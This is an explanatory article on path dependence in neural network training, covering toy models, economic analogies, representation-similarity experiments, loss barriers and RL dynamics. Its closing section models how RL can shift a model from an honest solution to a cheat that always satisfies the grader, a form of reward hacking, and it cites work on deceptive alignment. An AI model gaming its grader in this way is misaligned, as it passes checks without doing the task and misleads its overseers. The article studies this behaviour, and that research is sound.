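# Path dependence in machine learning: how the route taken in training shapes problem-solving strategies and capabilities

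## What does it mean for training to be path dependent?

Training is path dependent when the resulting system depends on the order and details of its training, not only on the data and the final objective. Two systems can train on the same examples with the same objective and reach the same score, yet get their answers in different ways because their training took different routes. How often this happens seems to vary with the kind of training and with what researchers measure.

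### Training in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, from a few hundred in a small network to billions in a large language model. Before training, the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Training changes the weights step by step. At each step, the network produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss combines the errors into one number, which is lower when the outputs are better. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. The process repeats with the next batch.

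Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the weights halfway through training depend on the route taken. Nobody can tell from the procedure alone whether the differences in weights between routes will fade or remain by the end.

Researchers test for path dependence using random seeds and checkpoints. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. Changing only the seed gives a second run that keeps every setting the experimenter chose deliberately. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. Researchers can examine it or resume training from it under changed conditions.

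Language models go through several stages of training. Pretraining, the first and largest, teaches the model to predict text. Many developers follow it with mid-training on selected data, often rich in reasoning. Post-training covers everything after that and consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains the model to imitate example responses, while RL trains it on its own attempts, making rewarded ones more likely. Because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, the route taken can affect the final model in more ways than it can in a single run on a fixed dataset.

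### One score, two strategies

A system's score does not show how it gets its answers. Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk on AI safety, borrows an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to sort objects into two classes from training data in which all the blue objects have one shape and all the red objects have another. It could sort by colour or by shape. Each strategy, or procedure for getting answers, is right on every training example. The two can give different answers only out of distribution, that is, on inputs unlike those seen in training. For example, they give opposite answers if the colours of the two shapes are swapped.

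A model small enough to work by hand shows how the route could determine which of them a model learns. Let *c* stand for colour (+1 for blue, −1 for red) and *s* for shape (+1 for the shape that blue objects have in training, −1 for the other). The model outputs *a*·*c* + *b*·*s*, where *a* and *b* are its only weights, and the correct output is +1 for the blue class and −1 for the red. In the training data *c* and *s* are always equal, so the squared error on every example is (*a* + *b* − 1)². Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them never changes.

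If the colour weight *a* starts at 0.6 and the shape weight *b* starts at 0, training ends with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Both models have zero loss, but they classify a blue object with the red objects' shape differently. The first outputs 0.6 and classifies it as blue, while the second outputs −0.6 and classifies it as red. More training on the same data will not reduce this difference, because there is no error left to correct.

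Adding weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, removes the effect. The gap between *a* and *b* then shrinks at every step until the two are equal, wherever they started. Whether training is path dependent therefore depends on the whole process, including any penalties, and the dataset and network design alone are not enough to predict it.

According to Hubinger, real image networks always end up sorting by colour rather than shape, even though both strategies fit the data. If that is right, inductive bias (whatever besides the data favours one solution over another) determines the strategy, rather than the training history. So the existence of a rival strategy is no evidence of path dependence. Training is path dependent only if some feature of the route affects which strategy the network ends up with.

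### The idea in economics

The term "path dependent" comes from economic history. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used it for a sequence of economic changes in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard, which grew out of attempts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States. Touch typing, when it arrived, was adapted to QWERTY from the outset. Typists had reason to learn the layout that offices owned, which gave offices more reason to buy it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering removed the original reason for it. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) developed the theory in *Competing Technologies, Increasing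 Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and showed that random events can commit an economy to one that is not necessarily efficient.

David linked his story to Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory that Hand explains in *History Matters*. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is blue, the urn then holds two blue balls and one red, so the chance of blue on the next draw is 2/3. If the second draw is also blue, the chance rises to 3/4. In general, when *k* of the first *r* draws were blue, the chance that the next one is blue is (*k* + 1)/(*r* + 2).

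In two draws, the probability of drawing two blues is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of two reds is the same. One of each has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 in each order, or 1/3 in total. The urn, now with four balls, is therefore equally likely to contain one, two or three blue ones. More generally, after *n* draws, each of the *n* + 1 possible mixtures is equally likely. Yet in any single urn, the proportion of blue balls settles towards a fixed value, which may be 70% in one urn and 15% in another.

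Early draws affect the final shares most. The first blue ball added raises the blue share from 50% to 67%, whereas adding one to an urn with fifty of each raises it to only about 50.5%. The first draw is random, but if it is blue, blue has a three-in-four chance of holding the majority in the long run.

The urn's early history permanently affects the proportions, but neither colour takes over. A takeover needs stronger feedback. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, studied a process in which the chance that a bin receives the next ball is proportional to the number of balls already in it, raised to a power *p*. With *p* = 1, this is Pólya's urn. When *p* is above 1, the process tends toward monopoly. At *p* = 2, for example, a lead of two balls to one gives the leader a 4/5 chance of the next ball instead of 2/3. When *p* is below 1, the leader's chance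 of getting the next ball is smaller than its current share, so the shares drift back toward equality whatever happened early on.

A head start makes an outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Hand simulated the urn with three colours, one for each type of nuclear reactor, and started with four balls for the light-water type and one for each rival. In ten simulations of 30 draws, light water finished with the largest share nine times and the smallest once, and its share ranged from 28% to 81%.

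Economists call the takeover case lock-in. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines it as a system's entry into the region around a stable state, which it can leave only if an outside force or shock moves it. The equivalent in training is an early strategy that persists even though later training would have allowed another. A system can lock in to an outcome as good as any other, as David argued in reply to critics who had treated path dependence as a claim that markets get stuck with bad products. The same is true of networks, since both two-weight models above are path dependent and neither is worse as measured by training loss.

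### Hebbar and Hubinger's definition

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger (2022) brought these questions together for machine learning in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They use "path dependence" to mean how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of how its training was set up and how it unfolded, and they describe two extremes.

When path dependence is high, the final model depends strongly on which circuits form early in training. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation.) These early circuits vary from run to run, and later training builds on them without deleting them. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the finished model by inspecting it halfway through training, even if it becomes much more capable afterward. To judge which of two possible final models is more likely,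 they have to reason through the order in which the model learns things.

When path dependence is low, different training runs produce similar models, and the order of learning does not affect the outcome. Late training often replaces clumsy early circuits with better ones. A fixed rule, such as "training settles on the smallest circuit that does the task", might then predict the outcome without reference to the route taken.

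Hebbar and Hubinger came to the subject through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For alignment, high and low path dependence each have advantages and drawbacks. If path dependence is high, an early check of a model's goals would be informative about the final model, and early corrections might last, but two laboratories with slightly different procedures might get systems that generalise differently. If it is low, the laboratories could expect similar results, but a late reorganisation of the model could make a reassuring mid-training check worthless.

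One of their diagrams shows how easily an observer could mistake path-independent training for path-dependent training. Two runs develop different, mutually exclusive components and seem to have diverged permanently. Then both runs develop a further component that destroys the earlier ones, and they end alike. Someone who stopped training before that point would have reported strong path dependence, so any such report is relative to how long the models were trained.

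The two authors stayed mostly agnostic about which picture is closer to the truth. In his talk, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but said both were real possibilities. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited copies of one language model that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited small networks that converged on an exact arithmetic algorithm after training for a long time without it.

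"Path dependence" in the post is really a bundle. Hebbar and Hubinger list eight properties that they suspect go together, and say plainly that they have no proof of it. Most of the list comes down to three questions that an experiment can answer:

1. Do repeated runs differ? Train several times with different seeds and compare the results. It also matters whether the runs spread along a continuum or fall into a few distinct clusters.
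2. Do small early interventions change the result? An intervention might be a few special examples, a brief penalty or a slightly different setup, applied early and then withdrawn.
3. Does a difference survive identical later training? Take models that have come to differ, train them in the same way from then on, and see whether they converge.

The remaining property on their list is whether a fixed rule can predict the final circuits. This is more a consequence of the answers than a separate test.

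The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Persistence is the easiest to misread. Suppose that every run forms the same circuit in the first tenth of training and keeps it to the end. The early model then predicts the final model perfectly, but so does any other run, so the route has made no difference. For this reason, Hebbar and Hubinger separate consistency over time from consistency between runs. They leave open whether more of one tends to mean less of the other. Runs may also differ by seed but resist deliberate nudges, or agree across every seed anyone tries and still respond to a nudge. Commenters on the post argued about this last case.

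### What counts as path dependence

One commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another took the other side of the bet and pointed to an online demonstration with a small network, two layers deep and 500 neurons wide, on toy data. The network learns a decision boundary, the line between the inputs it assigns to one class and those it assigns to the other. Training with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss and so pushes many of them toward zero, produces a different boundary from ordinary training. The second commenter applied the penalty for only about 100 steps and then switched it off. For at least 5,000 further steps, the network kept a boundary different from the ordinary one, even though the objective was now the same as in ordinary training.

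The commenter thought this was a hard test for path dependence, because the route seems least likely to matter when the data is simple, the network is wide and the gradients are exact. A brief early intervention still changed the result, and the change lasted through a long stretch of ordinary training. This shows that path dependence can occur, but it is a single toy case, and the change might not last beyond 5,000 steps.

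In reply, the sceptic conceded nearly all of this but objected to calling it path dependence. The disagreement can be illustrated with a hypothetical training process in which all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same end state. Reaching a different end state by chance is about as likely as getting 50 heads in a row from a fair coin, but a simple nudge, such as 100 steps of a penalty, might bring it about reliably. For the commenter with the L1 example, that process is path dependent, because an easy change to the route leads to a different end state. The sceptic reserved the term for variation that ordinary training produces, so a process in which practically every ordinary run ends in the same place would not qualify, even if an experimenter could make it end elsewhere.

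So the two sides agreed about the network but disagreed about which of the three questions defines path dependence. A laboratory that wants to know whether repeating its recipe will give the same kind of model needs the narrow sense, variation across ordinary runs. The broad sense also includes the effects of deliberate changes, which anyone who hopes to steer a model by acting early needs to know. The sections below present evidence of both kinds, labeled by sense.

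Other commenters doubted that a general verdict was possible. One suggested asking about particular training processes instead of machine learning as a whole. This fits the two-weight model, where weight decay alone reversed the answer. Another expected the safety-relevant cases to come mainly from training in which a model's behaviour affects its own later training data, as in RL.

It has also been suggested that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours. This separates three things that training history might affect: the score, the strategy and the representation. The score is how often a system is right. The strategy is how it gets its answers, and differences in strategy show up mainly out of distribution. The representation, which underlies both, is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. Hebbar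 and Hubinger imagine one model that stores the fact that apples are red in two neurons of its third layer and another that stores it in a different kind of component in its second layer, though the two could answer every question about apples identically.

*Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 physics conference abstract, describes an experiment that tests this possibility. The experiment used three simple tasks: recognising phases of a model magnet, addition in which the numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and reading handwritten digits. It induced two kinds of learning on each task. In one, performance on new examples improved steadily along with performance on the training data. In the other, it improved only after a long period of overtraining. The abstract then compares the insides of the resulting networks. Comparing only their scores could have missed internal differences,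 and comparing their raw weights would have exaggerated them, since swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

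## How do researchers test whether training history matters?

To test for path dependence, researchers need to give networks different early training, put them through the same later training, and check whether the early difference still has an effect. Training one network on task A then task B, and another on B then A, is not enough, because the most recent task dominates the result. Training on new data overwrites weights that the old task relied on, and performance on the old task can collapse, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Each network will be good at its last task and poor at its first, so the two will differ mainly because their latest training differs.

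### A common final stage

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, added a third stage that both networks share. The networks start from identical weights, but one trains on A, then B, then C, and the other on B, then A, then C. During C, which Mutlu calls common relaxation, both networks receive the same batches in the same order for the same number of training steps. Any remaining difference must therefore come from the first two stages. Using the same starting weights also rules out another kind of history, the traces that initial weights can leave in a finished network.

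The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Stage A used the digits 0 to 4 and stage B used 5 to 9, and the network made ten passes through each stage's data. Stage C used all ten digits, with 5,000 images of each. The network was small, with two convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image), a layer of 128 units and ten outputs.

Other parts of the training state besides the weights can carry history into a new stage. Most training methods use momentum, a running average of past gradients that influences the next step. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys such carriers and classifies them by source, how long they last and whether an experimenter can see and reset them. The influence of a past gradient on momentum halves every log 0.5 / log *β* steps, where *β* is the share of the running average that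 is kept at each step. This takes between six and seven steps at *β* = 0.9, the value in Mutlu's experiments, and almost 700 at *β* = 0.999. Some networks also keep running statistics of their own activity. Mutlu cleared the momentum before stage C and used a network without running statistics, so only the weights carried history into that stage.

### Comparing representations with CKA

Comparing the two networks unit by unit would be misleading, because the twelfth unit in one need not correspond to the twelfth unit in the other. Mutlu instead used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing networks. CKA uses the activity that each image in a set produces in a layer of each network. For each network, it calculates how similar the activity is for every pair of images, then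 it measures how well the two resulting tables of similarities agree. If both networks represent a certain 4 and a certain 9 as similar, and a certain 1 as unlike either, that counts toward agreement even if different units are responsible.

Let *X* be the first network's activity, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let *Y* be the second network's activity on the same images. After subtracting the mean of each column, the simplest version is

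CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the two tables are the same up to a constant factor. Reordering the units does not change it, and neither does rotating the whole pattern of activity or multiplying it by a constant.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a method based on linear regression and at most about 15% for several older methods based on correlation.

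Mutlu's history score is one minus the average CKA at two layers, the second convolutional layer and the 128-unit layer:

*H* = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂) / 2

A score of 0 means perfect agreement at both layers. Mutlu calculated it on 200 test images of each digit.

### Same accuracy, different representations

Mutlu decided in advance to count two networks as matching in behaviour if their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both were at least 97%. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion within 10,000 common updates. At the first checkpoint where each pair matched, the history score averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. Despite their similar accuracy, the paired networks gave different answers on about 3.1% of images.

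To test whether the difference would fade with longer training, Mutlu trained five pairs for 50,000 updates, about 128 passes through the shared images. The average score rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 after 50,000, with four of the five scores increasing. After 50,000 updates, the accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average. Five pairs are too few to establish that the difference grows, but it clearly wasn't fading.

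The effect might also have depended on learning the digits in two halves, so Mutlu ran a version in which A and B both contained all ten digits, upright in A and rotated 90 degrees in B. C contained both orientations. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average score was 0.162.

To check whether the different representations were simply worse, Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 common updates and trained a new linear classifier on the 128-unit layer of each. A linear classifier can only add up weighted activities, so it works well only if the information is already easy to read off. With 25 labelled images per digit, the classifiers built on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were about one percentage point more accurate, although the uncertainty range just included zero. The advantage was 0.58 points with 50 images per digit and 0.09 points with 500.

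At 500 images per digit, Mutlu also showed that the classifiers were practically equivalent. Failing to find a difference would not have established this, because small or noisy experiments often miss one. Mutlu therefore used an equivalence test, as Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend for such claims. The test requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall inside a margin chosen beforehand. The margin was ±0.5 percentage points, and the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.22. The two training histories had left nearly the same information about the digits but arranged it differently, and the arrangement seems to matter slightly when labels are scarce.

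Mutlu also investigated why the difference persists. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. On examples where this happens, a unit passes back no gradient, so training cannot adjust its incoming weights. This could reduce the network's plasticity, its capacity to keep learning, and so preserve the effects of the early stages. Mutlu compared these units with "leaky" ones, which still respond weakly to negative inputs, at the same learning rate. After 50,000 common updates, the score was 0.115 with leaky units and 0.155 with ordinary ones, and the leaky networks scored lower in all five pairs. The result is only suggestive, because standard significance tests did not confirm the gap between the scores and changing the units affects the whole course of training.

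### How different are two ordinary runs?

Mutlu does not report a control in which two networks start with the same weights and both train on A, then B, then C, but see the images in a different random order within A and B. If such pairs also had a history score of about 0.14, reversing the tasks would have added nothing to the effect of ordinary batch noise.

The score is hard to interpret without that comparison. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. The Brbic Lab at EPFL, a Swiss university, found that raw similarity scores rise as representations get wider, even when the representations are unrelated, so it calibrates the scores against a baseline. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with the same design and data but different starting weights, CKA was below 1, though it was closer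 to 1 in wider networks. Almost any two separate runs are therefore likely to have a positive history score.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much randomness in training affects the resulting networks. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 networks for each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in the order of their training data disagreed on 10.6% of test images. Networks with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7%. When they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, disagreement was again 10.6%. CKA also varied little between sources of randomness. It seems that even a tiny difference can make networks diverge about as much as entirely new starting weights do.

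Much of Mutlu's score could therefore plausibly be ordinary divergence, but the disagreement figures suggest that reversing the tasks did add something. On MNIST, Summers and Dinneen found that ordinary runs disagreed on only about 0.55% of images, compared with roughly 3% for Mutlu's pairs. Part of this gap is due to accuracy, which was 99.1% in Summers and Dinneen's networks and about 98.5% in Mutlu's. Two classifiers can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, so disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. This maximum is about 1.7% for Summers and Dinneen's networks, and ordinary runs reached a third of it. For Mutlu's networks after 10,000 common updates, the maximum is about 2.9%, and disagreement was 2.74%. If Mutlu measured disagreement and accuracy on the same images, the paired networks made almost entirely different mistakes, whereas ordinary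 runs make mostly the same ones. But the two studies used different networks and training settings, so this comparison cannot replace the missing control.

The starting weights and the common stage were identical, so a positive score shows that early training had a lasting effect, which is path dependence in the broad sense. Because of the omission, however, the experiment can't show whether the order of the tasks caused that effect or whether any early disturbance would have done the same.

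### Branching a single run

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied disturbances directly, by splitting a run in two. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network up to a chosen time.
2. Make two copies, and slightly perturb the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches and the same random choices.
4. Measure how far apart they have ended up.

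The researchers confirmed that the two copies finish identical without a perturbation, so any difference they measure is an effect of the perturbation. By varying its size and timing, they can find out when a run is sensitive. They used one kind of perturbation that imitates a single extra training step on a random batch and another that adds random noise in all directions.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend a more general version called branch-and-hold. The experimenter saves the complete state of training, including momentum, and starts two branches that differ in one respect, such as whether the momentum is kept or cleared. Both branches replay the same batches long enough for that change to take effect, then resume normal training. The experimenter compares them at the end of the replay and again at the end of training, and repeats the procedure with several seeds. Papers often change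 the optimizer and the data order together and report one overall improvement, so readers cannot tell which change mattered.

### The loss barrier

To measure divergence, Kwok and colleagues relied mainly on the loss barrier, the rise in error along a straight line between the weights of two trained networks. If the weights are *θ* and *θ*′ and *L* is the training loss, the barrier is the largest value, for *α* between 0 and 1, of

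*L*(*αθ* + (1 − *α*)*θ*′) − *αL*(*θ*) − (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*′)

The first term is the loss of a blended network, whose weights are a weighted average of the two networks' weights. The other terms subtract the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions. A high barrier means that the blend performs much worse than either network. When the barrier is near zero, researchers usually take the two networks to lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

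A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with one input *x* might add the outputs of two ReLU units. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1, one unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, and the network outputs the absolute value of *x*. Swapping the two weights swaps the units' roles but doesn't change the output. If the task is to compute the absolute value, both networks are always correct. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the network always outputs 0, which is wrong for every input except 0.

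Researchers therefore match the hidden units first, reordering one network's units so that its weights or activities are as close as possible to the other's. In the example, matching makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments on image networks, matching did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the perturbed copies had probably come to compute different functions, although matching algorithms are approximate and could have missed a better arrangement.

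The size of the barrier depended heavily on when the perturbation occurred. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a perturbation at the very start produced a large barrier even when its size was 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights. Changing one weight by much less than the noise that computer hardware introduces was enough. The same perturbations had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only perturbations as large as about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier. Ordinary runs contain larger disturbances than one altered weight, so they should diverge early too. This is path dependence in the narrow sense, at least for the basin where a run ends.

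Summers and Dinneen seem to have found the opposite. They kept their CIFAR-10 runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the random choices differ. Accuracy in the finished networks varied nearly as much as when the runs had differed from the start. But their random choices kept differing until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each run once. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, which can be wide among networks in one basin. A run may therefore settle into its basin early while many details of the network are still undecided.

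Early perturbations led to lower barriers in wider, shallower networks and in networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but combining the two changes did not remove the barriers at initialization. Networks that began from pretrained weights were far more stable than networks that began from random ones, though more pretraining did not always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on two language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. A newer language model, OLMo, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. A new stage of training can therefore bring back some of the early sensitivity.

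### From different weights to different strategies

None of these measures was designed to identify a strategy, but some come closer than others. Distance between weights is the least informative. The two absolute-value networks do exactly the same thing even though their weights are some distance apart. This also happens in practice. When Kwok and colleagues took image networks pretrained on one set of photographs and fine-tuned them on another, perturbed copies ended about 39 units apart in weight space with a barrier of 0.00. In fine-tuned BERT models, distance and barrier had little or no relation. A barrier is more informative, especially after matching, and barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT have helped researchers tell apart models that generalise differently. But networks with a low barrier between them can still differ. Kwok and colleagues found somewhat different representations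 even in copies with no barrier between them.

Representational difference is closer to a difference in strategy, because it concerns how a network responds to inputs. But CKA can understate or overstate similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes two identical representations whose CKA falls almost to zero when a single example in one of them is shifted, even though the classes remain just as easy to separate. To see how CKA can overstate similarity, suppose that one network trained on the coloured shapes from the previous section has a single unit encoding colour, and another has a single unit encoding shape. Their CKA is 1 on the training data, where colour and shape always go together, but 0 on a test set with all four combinations in equal numbers. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA on familiar data and still use different strategies.

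The levels also do not always change together. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that, in networks that process sequences step by step, harder tasks made the internal activity of different runs more alike but their weights less alike, and had mixed effects on behaviour.

Disagreement in predictions comes closest to measuring a difference in strategy, since a different strategy matters only if it leads to different answers somewhere. But two networks that rely on the same visual cues may still disagree about a badly written 7. When a one-bit change leads to disagreement on a tenth of all photographs, researchers cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the networks use different cues or resolve borderline cases differently. Complete agreement does not prove a shared strategy either, as the example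 of colour and shape shows.

To test directly whether networks use different strategies, researchers need to examine the computation inside them or use out-of-distribution inputs on which the candidate strategies would give different answers. Mutlu's study used only ordinary and rotated digits, so it provides evidence that training history can shape representations and individual answers, but does not show whether the paired networks recognised digits by different procedures.

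## How can an early strategy keep a later one from forming?

Later training can replace an early strategy only if it pushes the weights toward a different one, and often that push is weak or missing. The early strategy may leave too little error to learn from, or training may strengthen it faster than the alternatives. The network may also have become worse at learning. In RL, the model may never try a different strategy and so get no training on it.

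### Too little error left

A network that has found one reliable feature (a property of the input) may learn little about others that would also work. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. Learning the first feature lowers the loss and shrinks the gradients that the network would need to learn the others.

The logistic loss, a standard choice for sorting inputs into two classes, makes the effect easy to calculate. Let the correct label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f* be the network's output. The product *m* = *y*·*f*, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope is

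1 / (1 + eᵐ)

Every weight's gradient on that example contains this factor, so it sets the strength of the learning signal. The factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once one feature has brought an example to a margin of 4, the example's learning signal for any other feature is about 28 times weaker than it was at the start.

The coloured shapes from the first section illustrate this if colour is made the stronger signal, so that *c* is +3 or −3 while *s* is still +1 or −1. The output is still *a*·*c* + *b*·*s*, but both weights now start at 0. The gradient for *a* is always three times the gradient for *b*, so colour contributes nine times as much to the margin as shape does. When the margin reaches 4, the shape weight *b* is only 0.4. The same amount of training on colourless objects would have raised it to about 1.6. Shape is equally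 informative in both cases, but its weight grows less when colour is present because the model fits the examples mostly through colour first.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed something similar with points arranged in two interlocking crescents, which only a curved boundary can separate. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to pass between them, the trained network relied on one coordinate and largely ignored the other. They could counteract this by penalizing large outputs, which discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature.

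Starvation slows learning but does not stop it, because the logistic loss never reaches zero and the shape weight keeps growing. Examples that the first feature gets wrong also keep a strong signal. At a margin of −4 the factor is 0.98, about 55 times its value at +4. If 1% of the objects had the wrong colour for their shape, and the network misclassified them by that margin, they would supply more than a third of the total signal. An early feature is therefore hardest to replace when it correctly classifies nearly all the training data. Even then, a few counterexamples can restart learning, although a large network may memorise them instead.

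### Self-reinforcement in RL

In RL, training also favours whatever the model already does. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, explored this in a 2026 post with a model that has only three possible actions. It chooses action *i* with probability

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

where θᵢ is an adjustable number called the action's logit. This formula is the softmax. Raising one logit makes its action more likely and all the others less likely.

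If action *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, the average reward is *J* = Σᵢ πᵢ*r*ᵢ. A small increase in θᵢ raises πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Multiplying each change by the corresponding reward and adding them up gives the gradient:

∂*J*/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *J*)

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, the amount by which it beats the current average. Each logit therefore grows at a rate equal to its action's probability times its advantage. If the model rarely takes an action, that action's logit grows slowly even when its advantage is large.

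Now suppose that actions 1 and 2 are equally good and better than action 3, so they have the same positive advantage *A*. The log of their probability ratio is θ₁ − θ₂, which grows at the rate *A*(π₁ − π₂). This rate is positive whenever action 1 is more probable than action 2, so any lead widens.

If three actions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.3 and the advantages are 0.7, 0.7 and −0.3. One gradient step of size 1 changes the logits by 0.14, 0.07 and −0.21. The probabilities of actions 1 and 2 rise to about 0.25 and 0.12, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to about 2.15, even though both actions earn the same reward.

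Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) proved that in the continuous-time version of the model, where steps are infinitely small, the ratio between the probabilities of the two best actions keeps rising if one of them starts ahead and there is at least one worse action. The pull weakens as failures become rarer, because with these rewards *A* equals the probability of the failing action. When the model fails only 1% of the time, the log ratio can grow by at most 0.01 per unit of training.

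An exactly even start should stay even, since π₁ − π₂ is then zero. But real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so chance can break the tie. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the model tries action 1 once and action 3 three times. The sampled average reward is 0.25. Action 1 made up a quarter of the attempts and beat the average by 0.75, so its logit rises by about 0.19. Action 2 did not come up, so its logit does not change. Action 1 is now about 1.2 times as likely as action 2 to come up on the next attempt. When Geodesic simulated many runs from an even start, they ended at widely different mixtures. The spread was smaller with larger batches and a lower learning rate, which bring the sampled updates closer to the exact gradient.

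The training algorithm affects how strongly a model is pulled toward solutions that are already probable. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. For two correct solutions with probabilities *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, log(*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ) grows at a rate of (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of a correct solution. This pull does not fade as failures disappear, and it continues until one solution takes over. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead evens out the probabilities of the preferred ones.

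The two analyses differ on GRPO, a widely used RL method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, GRPO gives correct solutions equal scores and so preserves their ratio on average, though random sampling can make the ratio drift and nothing corrects it. Geodesic expects GRPO to behave much like its own model. The difference seems to come from an assumption about updates. In Geodesic's softmax, a solution's advantage is multiplied by its sampling probability, so common solutions gain more, whereas in the other analysis equal scores produce equal proportional growth. Chance can determine which solution dominates under either assumption, but only Geodesic's also steadily favors the most common one.

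### An honest solution and a cheat

Competing strategies usually earn somewhat different rewards. Geodesic also modelled a case in which failing a task earns a reward of 0 and cheating earns 1, because the cheat always satisfies the grader. Attempting the tasks honestly earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of them.

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.18 for the honest solution, 0.02 for the cheat and 0.8 for failure. The average reward is 0.164. The cheat has the larger advantage, 0.836 against 0.636, but the model tries it so rarely that its logit grows by only 0.017 per unit of training. The honest solution's logit grows by 0.114, almost seven times as fast, so the honest solution can pull further ahead even though it earns less.

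As failures disappear, the average reward rises. Once it passes 0.8, the honest solution is worse than average and its logit starts to fall. This happens when the cheat is more than four times as likely as failure, which will eventually be true of even a rare cheat if failures become rare enough. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that in continuous time the model always ends with the highest-reward action, so a favourable start can delay the cheat but not prevent it.

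Sampled runs are less predictable. Some of Geodesic's runs sampled the cheat early and learned it, even though the exact gradient would have led from the same starting points to the honest solution over the same number of steps. Luck can also protect the honest solution. A cheat with a probability of one in a million contributes to the exact gradient from the first step, but it contributes nothing to a sampled gradient until the model tries it, and a training run of practical length might end before then. The proof therefore gives little indication of how long an honest strategy would last in practice.

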